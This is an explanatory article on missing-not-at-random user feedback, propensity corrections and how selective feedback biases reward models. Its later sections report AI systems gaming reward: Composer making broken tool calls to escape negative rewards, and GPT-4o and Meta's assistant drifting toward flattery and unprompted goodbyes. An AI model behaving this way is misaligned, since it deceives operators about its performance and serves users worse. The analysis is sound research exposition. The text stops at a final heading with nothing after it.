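# Missing-not-at-random feedback and propensity corrections for learning from deployment logs

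## What does it mean for user feedback to be missing not at random?

User feedback is missing not at random when the chance that people rate something depends on the rating they would have given. This is typical of AI assistants in everyday use. Users rate few of an assistant's answers, and they may be more likely to rate an answer when it disappoints them. The ratings would then overrepresent dissatisfied users, and their average would understate how well the assistant serves its users. Survey statisticians encountered the same problem when people skipped questions, as did recommender-system researchers when users left films and songs unrated. Many of the corrections these fields developed use a *propensity*, the probability of observing a given value. An analyst who knows which ratings were unlikely to be observed can give them more weight.

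### What a deployment log holds

A deployment log records the prompts, responses and user reactions from a system in use. Companies rarely publish theirs, but Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a public one, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. It contains 1 million conversations and over 2.5 million turns, with timestamps, the user's state and country, a hashed IP address and request headers.

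Feedback comes in several forms, the most obvious being a button. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the options in ChatGPT in 2023. Users could click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, either of which opened a text window. Whenever they requested a new version of an answer, they were also asked whether it was better, worse or the same. In Meta's assistant, users can hold a finger on a message and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

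Users also give feedback without meaning to rate anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use clicks, copies and skips. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses whether the user sends another message, and that message's length and sentiment.

Users also complain or give thanks in the conversation itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. Reading 223 conversations by hand, they found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them, and only nine instances were positive. An automatic search of a much larger collection found about 15 negative remarks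 for every positive one. Their explanation is that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets the user nothing, so the motive to react depends on satisfaction. The ratio alone does not prove this, since bad answers would also produce complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also found that praise was rare and that more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations contain feedback. Feedback is therefore missing much less often in some parts of a log than in others.

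Operators use these reactions to build a *reward model*, which scores responses by how much people would approve of them. Han and colleagues labelled a million of Meta's logged responses 1 if they had received a Love Reaction and 0 if they had not, and trained a model to predict the label. They used its scores to compare candidate versions of the assistant before release and to train the assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step. The assistant writes several responses to a prompt, each response is scored using the reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT included a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so any bias in which users clicked could affect the assistant's behaviour.

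### Rubin's three cases

Let X be a prompt, its response, and anything else the log records about the occasion, such as the date or how often the user visits. Let Y be 1 if the response satisfied the user and 0 if it did not. Let R be 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 if not. Every response has a Y, but the operator learns it only when R = 1. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses Y and R the same way for chatbots. Some of the statistical literature reverses R, so that 1 marks a missing value.

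Y measures whether users approve of a response, and they sometimes approve of bad ones. Liu and colleagues noticed users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused. The log would contain this praise even if no feedback were missing.

The classification of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that causes values to be missing. Textbooks now derive three cases from his answer.

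Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same number for every response. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, give the example of a school health survey in which some students accidentally lose their questionnaires. A chat assistant's ratings would be MCAR if every user rated every response and a disk failure then destroyed a random 98% of the ratings. The surviving 2% would be a random sample, so their average would differ from the average of all the ratings only by sampling error.

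Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance of feedback may depend on what the log records but, given that, does not depend on satisfaction: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 people, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, though the association was weak and the sample does not represent users in general. Suppose that daily users receive half of all responses, find 90% of them satisfactory and rate 3%. Occasional users receive the other half, find 70% satisfactory and rate 1%. Within each group, satisfaction does not affect the chance of rating. Of 100,000 responses, 2,000 are then rated, and 1,700 of those ratings are thumbs up, so the raw average is 85% when the true satisfaction rate is 80%. Averaging the ratings can therefore mislead even when data are missing "at random", and Mohan and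 Pearl cite several writers who call the name a misnomer. If the log records how often each user visits, the bias is easy to correct. The ratings are representative within each group, so weighting the group averages of 90% and 70% by each group's share of all responses gives 80%.

Feedback is *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance of receiving it still depends on Y after X is fixed. In the school survey, this happens when overweight students are too embarrassed to report their weight. In the chat log, it happens when two people with the same habits ask the same question and get the same answer, so they have the same X, but one is annoyed and clicks to give feedback while the other is satisfied and closes the window. Van Buuren's textbook, in its section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, gives an example from opinion polling, where people with weaker opinions respond less often. Users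 who find an answer merely adequate may also respond less often.

Whether feedback is MAR or MNAR depends on what the log contains as well as on how users behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a large-scale chat product, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and react to the final answer instead. That pattern is compatible with MAR, because the log contains the text and an analyst can tell a question from an answer. But logs don't record who has noticed the feedback button. Of the 78 respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had sent no feedback and gave a reason, about a third had not known that they could. If people who notice the button also tend to be happier or unhappier with the product, then R and Y are related even with X fixed, and the feedback is MNAR even if no one's mood prompted a click. The log alone cannot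 show which case holds, and the National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) treats reliance on untestable assumptions as a basic feature of inference from incomplete data.

Two details of terminology cause confusion in the literature. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper never mentions "missing completely at random" (MCAR). Rubin defines a separate condition, "observed at random", which combined with "missing at random" (MAR) gives one version of MCAR. They also show that Rubin's definition of MAR concerns only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The equation above follows the later usage.

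The distinction between MAR and MNAR determines whether a likelihood-based method, which tries to maximise the probability of the logged data, can ignore the missingness. A rated response contributes P(Y | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y) to that probability. A silent one contributes the sum of P(Y | X) × P(R = 0 | X, Y) over both values of Y. Under MAR, the factor for R does not depend on Y, so the sum for a silent response reduces to P(R = 0 | X). If the parameters governing missingness are also distinct from those governing satisfaction, an analyst can drop the factors for R and fit P(Y | X) to the rated responses alone. Rubin proved that MAR and distinct parameters are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the missingness always leads to correct inferences. Under MNAR, the factor for R depends on Y and cannot be dropped, so an analyst who wants to know how satisfied users are has to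 assume something about why they click.

### A log that is half thumbs-down

The simplest MNAR model has only two response propensities, e1 and e0. A satisfied user gives feedback with probability e1 = P(R = 1 | Y = 1), and a dissatisfied user gives feedback with probability e0 = P(R = 1 | Y = 0). Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 responses and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time, dissatisfied users click thumbs down 4% of the time, and nobody clicks the wrong button.

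| | Responses | Response propensity | Clicks in the log | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80,000 | e1 = 1% | 800 thumbs up | 79,200 |
| Dissatisfied | 20,000 | e0 = 4% | 800 thumbs down | 19,200 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.6% | 1,600 | 98,400 |

The operator sees only the clicks and the total number of responses. Half the clicks are thumbs up, so the apparent satisfaction is 50%, thirty points below the truth. In general, if p is the true share of satisfied users, the share of thumbs up among the clicks is

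p·e1 / (p·e1 + (1 − p)·e0).

The odds of a thumbs-up in the log equal the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by e1/e0. Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and e1/e0 is 1/4, so the odds in the log are even. More traffic would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. A million responses would give 8,000 clicks of each kind, which is still 50% thumbs-up rather than the true 80%.

Gaps of this size may well occur in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco, who describe chatbot feedback as MNAR, cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% according to raw feedback and 83% after correction. If the difference in propensities accounted for the whole gap, dissatisfied users of that system would have been about nine and a half times as likely to react as satisfied ones. The 83% deserves some caution because a correction method produced it, and it comes from a 2025 publication that Morandi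 co-wrote to disclose that method.

A single pair of propensities is also a simplification, because both can vary with X, giving e1(X) and e0(X). Wang and colleagues observe that people copy a good answer to a factual question into their notes but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed. Also, e0 is not always larger than e1. A heart has no negative counterpart, so a log of Love Reactions doesn't record dissatisfaction. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to say goodbye.

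### Two filters between a response and a rating

An assistant could produce a vast number of responses to any prompt, but the user normally sees only one. The probability that the system shows a particular response is its *action propensity*, and the probability that the user then gives feedback on it is the *response propensity*. A rating enters the log only if both events happen, so its probability is the product of the two. Suppose a system shows a certain draft to 10% of the people who ask a given question, and users react at the rates in the table. Then each asker who would like the draft has a 0.1% chance of leaving a thumbs-up on it, and each who would dislike it has a 0.4% chance of leaving a thumbs-down.

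The operator controls the action propensity and can record it or choose it outright, as Han and colleagues did in a live test that assigned users at random to one of three versions of Meta's assistant. Nobody at the company sets the response propensity, and under MNAR it depends on the quantity that is missing. Random assignment made the three groups of users alike, but the version they used could still affect how inclined they were to tap a heart. The version trained hardest to win Love Reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, and when Han and colleagues read its answers, the change they noticed most was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Users may have been happier with it, or they may have been about as happy as before and readier to send a heart to something so affectionate. The number of hearts is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Han and colleagues say explicitly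 that they treat hearts as a proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

Wang and colleagues use "action propensity" for the chance that the *user* acts, which is the response propensity defined above.

### What the operator might want to know

How much harm missing feedback does depends on what is being estimated. One possible target is average satisfaction, E[Y], which is 80% in the example. This is the figure to report when describing how the product is doing, but the average of the clicks estimates E[Y | R = 1] instead.

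A reward model must estimate P(Y = 1 | X) for each response accurately enough to rank responses against each other. An accurate average score does not guarantee this. If propensities vary with the topic or tone of a response, the errors in the scores vary too, and they may cancel in the average but still make the ranking wrong.

Often the operator only wants to compare two models. OpenAI, for instance, looks at thumbs among other measures when it tries a new version on a small number of users. Such a comparison can rank the models correctly even when selection biases the average for each. The log multiplies the true odds of satisfaction by e1/e0, so two models with the same e1/e0 keep their order. Suppose a second model satisfies 85% of users, with the same click rates as in the running example. It collects 850 thumbs up and 600 thumbs down, an apparent 59% against the first model's 50%.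 Both figures are too low and the gap is too wide, but the better model is ahead. Suppose a third model satisfies exactly 80%, like the first, but its warm sign-offs lead satisfied users to click 2% of the time instead of 1%. It collects 1,600 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, an apparent 67%, so it ranks highest of the three even though it satisfies fewer users than the second.

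## What did research on recommender systems find about missing ratings?

Recommender systems predict what people would think of films, songs or products they have not yet rated, usually from the ratings of other people with similar tastes. Researchers long trained and tested them on whatever ratings users had chosen to leave, which typically covered 1% to 5% of all possible user-item pairs. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, note that high ratings dominated several well-known film datasets, and that about 90% of ratings on YouTube were the maximum five stars. The ratings alone cannot show whether people like most of what they come across or mainly rate what they like.

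*Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, 2005) showed that, on artificial data, a model could recover both the ratings and the process that determined which ones were missing. To find out what real users leave unrated, researchers had to collect ratings that users would not have volunteered.

### The Yahoo! Music studies

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) studied users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five, and their ratings influenced what their station played. Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 users took part. Most of the analysis concerns the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the study's 1,000 songs.

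The study first asked users about their rating habits, and 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. While 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said this for songs they hated and only 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues (2011) attribute this pattern to the product's design. Rating was the only way to control the music, so users had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

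Each user then rated ten songs drawn at random from the 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each to listen to. These ratings were far lower than those the same users had volunteered. The table uses figures that *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) reports from the data. The third column is the product of the first two, rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Rating | Share of randomly chosen songs | Chance that the log holds the rating | Implied share of volunteered ratings |
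|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 51% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 2 stars | 25% | 1.0% | 13% |
| 3 stars | 15% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 5.7% | 16% |
| 5 stars | 3% | 18.0% | 25% |

Users gave four or five stars to about 8% of the randomly selected songs, but to about 40% of the songs they chose to rate. They were about fifteen times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star.

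Marlin and colleagues found about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both in the survey and during normal use. The two ratings agreed well, which suggests that the gap isn't due to people rating more harshly in a survey. The gap also appears within individual songs, so the choice of songs doesn't explain it. The researchers concede that the gap is not conclusive evidence of MNAR. If jazz fans mostly hear and rate jazz, for instance, their other ratings might account for which songs they rated, and the data could still be MAR. The researchers base their case against MAR on the gap together with what users said about their own habits.

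In the survey, users said they rated songs they hated much more often than neutral ones, but in the table, a one-star song was only about half as likely as a three-star song to have a rating. This is probably because users had steered their stations away from music they disliked and seldom heard it. The chances in the table therefore reflect both whether the user heard the song and whether they then rated it.

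### What modelling the missingness achieved

Marlin and colleagues next trained two versions of a model on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. Both versions sorted users into groups with similar tastes. The version that assumed MAR was wrong by 1.21 stars on average. The other version also included, for each of the five star values, the probability that a user would rate a song deserving that value. Marlin and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 400 other users' volunteered ratings and ratings of random songs. This version was wrong by 0.71 stars on average.

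Much of that gain came from lowering the predictions overall. Given the shares in the table, predicting one star for every song would be off by only about 0.83 stars on average. The MAR model did worse than this because it had learned from volunteered ratings to predict generally high ratings.

The improvement also depended on having the right five probabilities. When the model had to learn them along with its other parameters, it still beat the MAR version but did not come close to 0.71, even when Marlin and colleagues gave it a strong prior centred on the good values. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two.

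*Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) showed that which model predicts best can depend on which ratings are used for testing. It compared models of missingness with three standard methods that assume ratings are missing at random (MAR). On randomly chosen songs, the models of missingness predicted ratings better than all three. On songs that users had chosen to rate, the plain grouping model predicted better than the versions that also modeled missingness, so a developer who tested only on those ratings would have picked a model that did worse on randomly chosen songs.

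The 2011 paper describes an extreme case in which users leave a rating only when it is five stars. A model trained on the log learns to predict five stars for everything. It makes no errors on held-out ratings from the same log, even if every unrated item deserves one star.

### Two datasets with random ratings

The public version of the LaunchCast data is now called Yahoo! R3. It covers 15,400 users and 1,000 songs, and its 54,000 ratings of randomly selected songs come from 5,400 of those users. Researchers usually use it alongside Coat, a much smaller shopping dataset in which 290 people rated coats from a catalogue of 300. Each person rated 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 selected at random, for totals of 6,960 and 4,640 ratings.

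Few other datasets have both kinds of rating, because ratings of randomly chosen items are hard to collect. People have to be persuaded to judge things they did not choose and may not enjoy. They can form an opinion of a song in thirty seconds, but a film would take an evening. A company that runs a recommender can commission such a study, as Yahoo did, while outside researchers depend on what companies release. As a result, much of the evidence on whether corrections work comes from ratings of a small number of songs and coats.

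### Treating unrated items as weak dislikes

Without ratings of randomly chosen items, an analyst has to make an assumption about the missing ratings. In *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random*, Steck (2010) looked for an assumption milder than MAR that would still allow a fair test. He measured the "top-k hit rate", the share of a user's relevant items that appear among the recommender's first k suggestions. In his film experiments, a film was relevant if the user would give it five stars.

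Steck's patent application, *Recommender System with Training Function Based on Non-Random Missing Data* (2012), explains that this measure requires only the relevant ratings to be missing at random. Suppose a user would give five stars to 40 films and has rated ten of them. If those ten are a random sample of the 40, and the recommender puts three of the ten in its top 20, the best estimate is that 30% of the 40 are in the top 20. It doesn't matter how the lower ratings went missing, though Steck assumes they are missing more often than the relevant ones.

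For training, Steck filled every gap with the same low rating and gave it a small weight. The model minimises the sum, over all users and items, of

weight × (rating − predicted rating)²,

plus a penalty on large parameters. Steck and Xin (2010), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, applied a similar objective to Netflix data, with an assumed rating of two stars. The largest weight they report is 0.005, against 1 for a real rating. Users had rated only about 1% of the possible pairs, so at that weight all the assumed ratings together counted about half as much as the real ones. That was enough to discourage the model from predicting high ratings for films that few people had chosen to rate. Steck reports hit rates 40–50% higher than those of methods that ignore missing ratings.

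Steck and Xin acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption about relevant ratings without the missing data, so they repeated the test under several others, including one in which a five-star rating was more likely to be observed if the film was popular. A small positive weight beat a weight of zero every time, but its advantage shrank as the assumed effect of popularity grew. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) calls such assumptions unlikely to hold in actual use because relevance is not the only influence on what people consume or rate.

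The approach also works only if people are more likely to give feedback when they are satisfied. In the chatbot example above, dissatisfied users click more readily, so counting silence as mild disapproval would push the estimate even further below the truth.

### Learning ratings and missingness together

Another option is to estimate from the data what a missing rating implies. A joint model does this by fitting two parts together, one that predicts ratings and one that predicts which items users will rate. If someone rates nearly every film they love, for example, an unrated film is probably not one they love.

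Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani (2014), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data*, built a model of this kind that uses matrix factorisation to predict both the ratings and which of them are observed. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts from how well the two lists match. In this model, the effect of a rating's value on its chance of being observed can differ between users and between items. The model can therefore represent one user who rates favourites and another who rates disappointments, or a product such as stationery that people rate only when it is defective.

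On held-out ratings that users volunteered, the joint model beat its MAR version on all five real datasets. On Yahoo's random songs, it did slightly worse than the MAR version, with an average log-likelihood of −1.578 against −1.566, where values closer to zero are better. A much simpler model from Marlin and Zemel, with one probability per star value, scored −1.277. A baseline that predicted the test set's actual star frequencies for every song scored best, at −1.227.

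On artificial data where ratings were missing in the way the joint model assumes, the model did predict the unobserved ratings better than its MAR version. The Yahoo result suggests that real ratings were missing in some other way, which the volunteered ratings did not reveal.

### Popularity bias and positivity bias

An item may have many ratings because it is well known or because people like it. Huang and colleagues call it *popularity bias* when the chance of a rating depends only on the item, and *positivity bias* when the chance depends only on the rating's value and rises with it. Popularity bias is MAR, because the log records the item, and positivity bias is MNAR.

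Positivity bias and popularity bias are easy to confuse. If only a few songs are good, positivity bias alone will concentrate ratings on those songs and make them look popular. If famous songs happen to be better than obscure ones, popularity bias alone will raise the average observed rating. In Yahoo! R3, the more popular songs tend to have higher ratings.

Huang and colleagues corrected for both at once by estimating a separate propensity for each combination of item and star value and using inverse propensity weighting. Yahoo! R3 has 5,000 such combinations, and they set aside only 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. Many combinations would have no ratings in that sample, so they smoothed the estimates by adding a small constant to the counts. The table gives the mean squared error on the remaining random ratings, with the same training procedure in every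 row.

| Correction | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Popularity only | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Positivity only | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.10 |

On Yahoo! R3, nearly all the improvement comes from correcting for positivity, and correcting for popularity alone makes the predictions worse. On Coat, either correction alone helps little, and combining them works better. The comparison somewhat favours the last two rows, since those methods learned their propensities partly from random ratings and the popularity correction did not. Huang and colleagues also simulated different mixes of the two biases. Correcting for the wrong one could do substantial harm, while the combined correction stayed close to the best result throughout.

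### From shared songs to one-off answers

LaunchCast provides good evidence that selection by value can be strong in a real product, but its fifteenfold difference can't be used to estimate e1/e0 for a chat assistant. A song could lack a rating because the user never heard it. The responses in a deployment log have normally reached a user, so whether they get feedback depends only on whether the user decides to react. The Yahoo! studies' evidence about that decision is self-reported, and users said they rated both songs they loved and songs they hated. They also rated songs to change what played next, and someone reading a finished answer may not have that incentive.

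Recommender methods also rely on many people rating the same items. Each of the 1,000 songs in the Yahoo! study already had at least 500 ratings, so a model could estimate one listener's missing rating from those of similar listeners. A chat assistant usually writes a new answer to each prompt, and that answer has one reader and at most one rating, so it has no popularity to estimate. Showing it to a randomly chosen user would reveal that user's opinion, which may differ from that of the person who asked the question. Given a random sample of ratings, an operator could still estimate a single e1 and e0 for all responses without shared items. Estimating propensities that vary by kind of response would require a model that can tell from the text which responses are alike.

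## How does selective feedback change what a reward model learns?

A reward model trained on rated responses learns how well a response satisfies the people who rate it, who may differ from the people who see it. This can leave the ranking of responses unchanged or reverse it, depending on how the ratio of the two feedback propensities, e1/e0, varies between responses.

### The distortion in log-odds

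Let p(x) be the probability that a response satisfies the user, where x is everything the reward model receives as input, including the prompt. As in the running example, the odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks are the true odds multiplied by e1/e0, except that each of these may now vary with x:

p(x)/(1 − p(x)) × e1(x)/e0(x).

A reward model for yes-or-no feedback usually computes a score, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. The score is then the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

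log-odds among those who react = true log-odds + log(e1(x)/e0(x)).

With enough ratings, a flexible model learns the left-hand side, so the last term is the entire distortion. It is zero when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to react, and negative when dissatisfied users are more likely to react. The action propensity does not appear because showing a response more often increases both kinds of clicks in the same proportion.

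### When the ratio is the same everywhere

If e1/e0 is 1/4 for every response, as in the running example, every score is too low by log 4, or about 1.39, but the order of the scores does not change.

Epidemiologists have long relied on this fact in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease ("cases") and people without it ("controls") at different rates. Suppose a disease affects 2 in 1,000 people exposed to some chemical and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, and a study recruits every patient but only one healthy person in 100. In the sample, about 17% of exposed people and 9% of the others are ill. Those risks are far too high, but the odds of illness are still twice as high for exposed people, as in the population. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to such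 a sample, as if they had followed a population forward in time, and still estimate everything correctly, including the odds ratios, except the intercept, which is the constant added to every prediction.

The result has two limits that matter for reward models. First, it depends on the logistic function. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites a proof that no other link between score and probability has this property, and *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) notes that the logistic form has to be justified for a continuous predictor. A large neural network can absorb a constant shift whatever the true pattern, but if a model is too simple to fit that pattern, its slopes may also change with who clicks. Second, the result does not recover absolute probabilities. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) explains that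 sampling that depends on the outcome leaves the conditional odds ratio identified but not the average difference in risk. An operator could therefore tell which of two responses is better, but not what share of users either satisfies.

Han and colleagues deliberately used such sampling to train Meta's reward model, raising the share of messages with a Love Reaction from about 0.1% to 10% in their training data. This multiplied the odds of a Love Reaction by about 111, which added about 4.7 to every score but did not change which messages the model should rank highest.

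### When the ratio depends on the prompt or the user

People might complain readily about broken code but rarely about a dull poem. A reward model trained on this feedback would underrate coding answers relative to poems. It would still rank two answers to the same coding question correctly, because the bias shifts both scores by the same amount.

This is often enough for training, which compares responses to one prompt at a time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the assistant maximises its reward while paying a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution gives each response y to a prompt the probability

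original probability of y × exp(β × reward of y) / Z,

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant c to every reward for that prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(βc), so the constant cancels. A distortion that depends only on the prompt therefore spoils comparisons between topics but does not change how this idealised assistant answers.

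Differences between users cancel in the same way if the model's input identifies the type of user. Otherwise, the opinions of frequent raters count for more. Suppose half of users rate 4% of answers and the other half rate 1%, regardless of satisfaction. A jokey answer satisfies 90% of the frequent raters and 40% of the others, for an average of 65%. A sober answer satisfies 60% and 80%, for an average of 70%. Among the ratings, however, the jokey answer has 80% approval and the sober one 64%. The ranking is reversed because frequent raters prefer the jokey answer and supply four times as many ratings, even though no individual's decision to rate depended on satisfaction.

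### When the ratio depends on the response

The wording of a response can itself influence who reacts. Imagine a plain answer and a flattering answer to the same question, with these invented propensities:

| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 80% | 60% |
| e1 (satisfied users who click) | 1% | 4% |
| e0 (dissatisfied users who click) | 4% | 2% |
| Thumbs up per 10,000 users | 80 | 240 |
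| Thumbs down per 10,000 users | 80 | 80 |
| Approval among clicks | 50% | 75% |
| True log-odds | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Distortion, log(e1/e0) | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds among clicks | 0.00 | 1.10 |

The flattering answer disappoints twice as many people as the plain answer, but it receives no more thumbs down because its disappointed readers are half as likely to leave one. Its satisfied readers are four times as likely to click thumbs up. A reward model trained on these clicks would score the flattering answer well above the plain one.

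The ranking reverses whenever the worse answer's advantage in e1/e0 is larger than the better answer's advantage in true odds. Here the plain answer's true odds are 4 to 1 and the flattering answer's are 1.5 to 1, so the plain answer leads by a factor of 2.7. The flattering answer's e1/e0 is eight times as high, so the ranking reverses. When answers are closer in quality, a much smaller difference is enough. If one satisfies 80% of users and the other 78%, they swap places when the worse answer's e1/e0 is 13% higher.

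Statisticians working on outcome-dependent sampling sometimes rule this case out by assumption. The first assumption in *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2022) is that the treatment does not change how selection depends on the outcome. For a reward model, the treatment is the choice of response, so the assumption would mean that no tone, length or closing phrase changes e1/e0. An operator can't check this from the clicks, but may be able to bound the ratio.

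### Why training seeks out the error

Suppose an operator uses the log-odds among clicks as the reward. Substituting it into the formula from Shapira and colleagues gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × (true odds)^β × (e1/e0)^β.

Doubling e1/e0 raises a response's reward exactly as much as doubling its true odds of satisfying the user. Whichever is easier to increase will probably account for more of the change in reward. If an assistant's drafts are about equally useful but differ widely in warmth, most of the variation in reward may come from differences in e1/e0.

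The table starts with an assistant that gives the plain and flattering answers equally often, and shows how its behavior changes as training optimizes more strongly for the distorted reward.

| Training pressure (β) | Flattering answers | Thumbs up among clicks | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| 1 | 75% | 71% | 65% |
| 2 | 90% | 74% | 62% |
| 4 | 99% | 75% | 60% |

The operator's measure improves at each step while users become less satisfied. With the true log-odds as the reward, the same training would have raised satisfaction towards 80%. A live test scored by thumbs ratings would not reveal the problem, because those ratings are distorted in the same way as the training data.

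Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in how often a trait appears equals the covariance, across the original model's responses, between the trait and exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Under light training, flattery therefore increases if flattering drafts have a higher average reward than the rest. The size of the effect also depends on how much the drafts vary. If the assistant almost never flatters, training has little flattery to amplify. Under heavy training, a few drafts with extreme rewards can dominate the covariance and even reverse the direction of the change.

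They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When they generated several new responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of candidates on those questions and fell on the others. These results support the amplification step, but in their theory the error comes from labelers who prefer agreement, not from selective response.

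### Goodbyes and broken tool calls

Meta's experiment with hearts is closer to selective response. The training labels counted silence as 0, so the reward model estimated p(x)·e1(x), the chance that a user is satisfied and also reacts. That chance is 0.8% for the plain answer above and 2.4% for the flattering one.

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Han and colleagues found that the word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline assistant's responses, 2.0% after moderate training on the reward and 2.8% after aggressive training. The two trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In some conversations the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The aggressive version's score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%.

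Hearts probably cluster at the end of a conversation, when people are inclined to react, and the reward model probably learned to favor the words that usually appear there. This is a more likely explanation for its preference for unprompted goodbyes than better service. The effect of timing would have cancelled if the model had compared only responses suited to the same point in a conversation.

A policy can also raise its score by preventing bad outcomes from being recorded, which amounts to lowering e0. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example in Composer, a coding model that the company Cursor trains on live user responses. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since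 those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Because Cursor's own data pipeline had discarded these examples, the company could fix the problem by counting broken calls as failures. An operator can't do the same when a dissatisfied user closes the window without leaving feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

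In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account in May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of the changes was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift. It called this an "early assessment" and noted that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse too.

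The tests before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

Like the extra hearts in Meta's live test, these facts fit two explanations of what the thumbs contributed. Agreeable answers may have had a higher p(x), a higher e1/e0, or both. Neither of OpenAI's accounts distinguishes between these explanations or gives reaction rates for different kinds of answer. The weakened primary signal could also have mattered more than either effect.

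Correcting for missing feedback would reduce the flattery if selective response caused it. But if users really did prefer the flattery, even a perfect correction would leave it in place, and the operator would need a training target other than immediate approval.

### Do people like flattery, or only react to it more?

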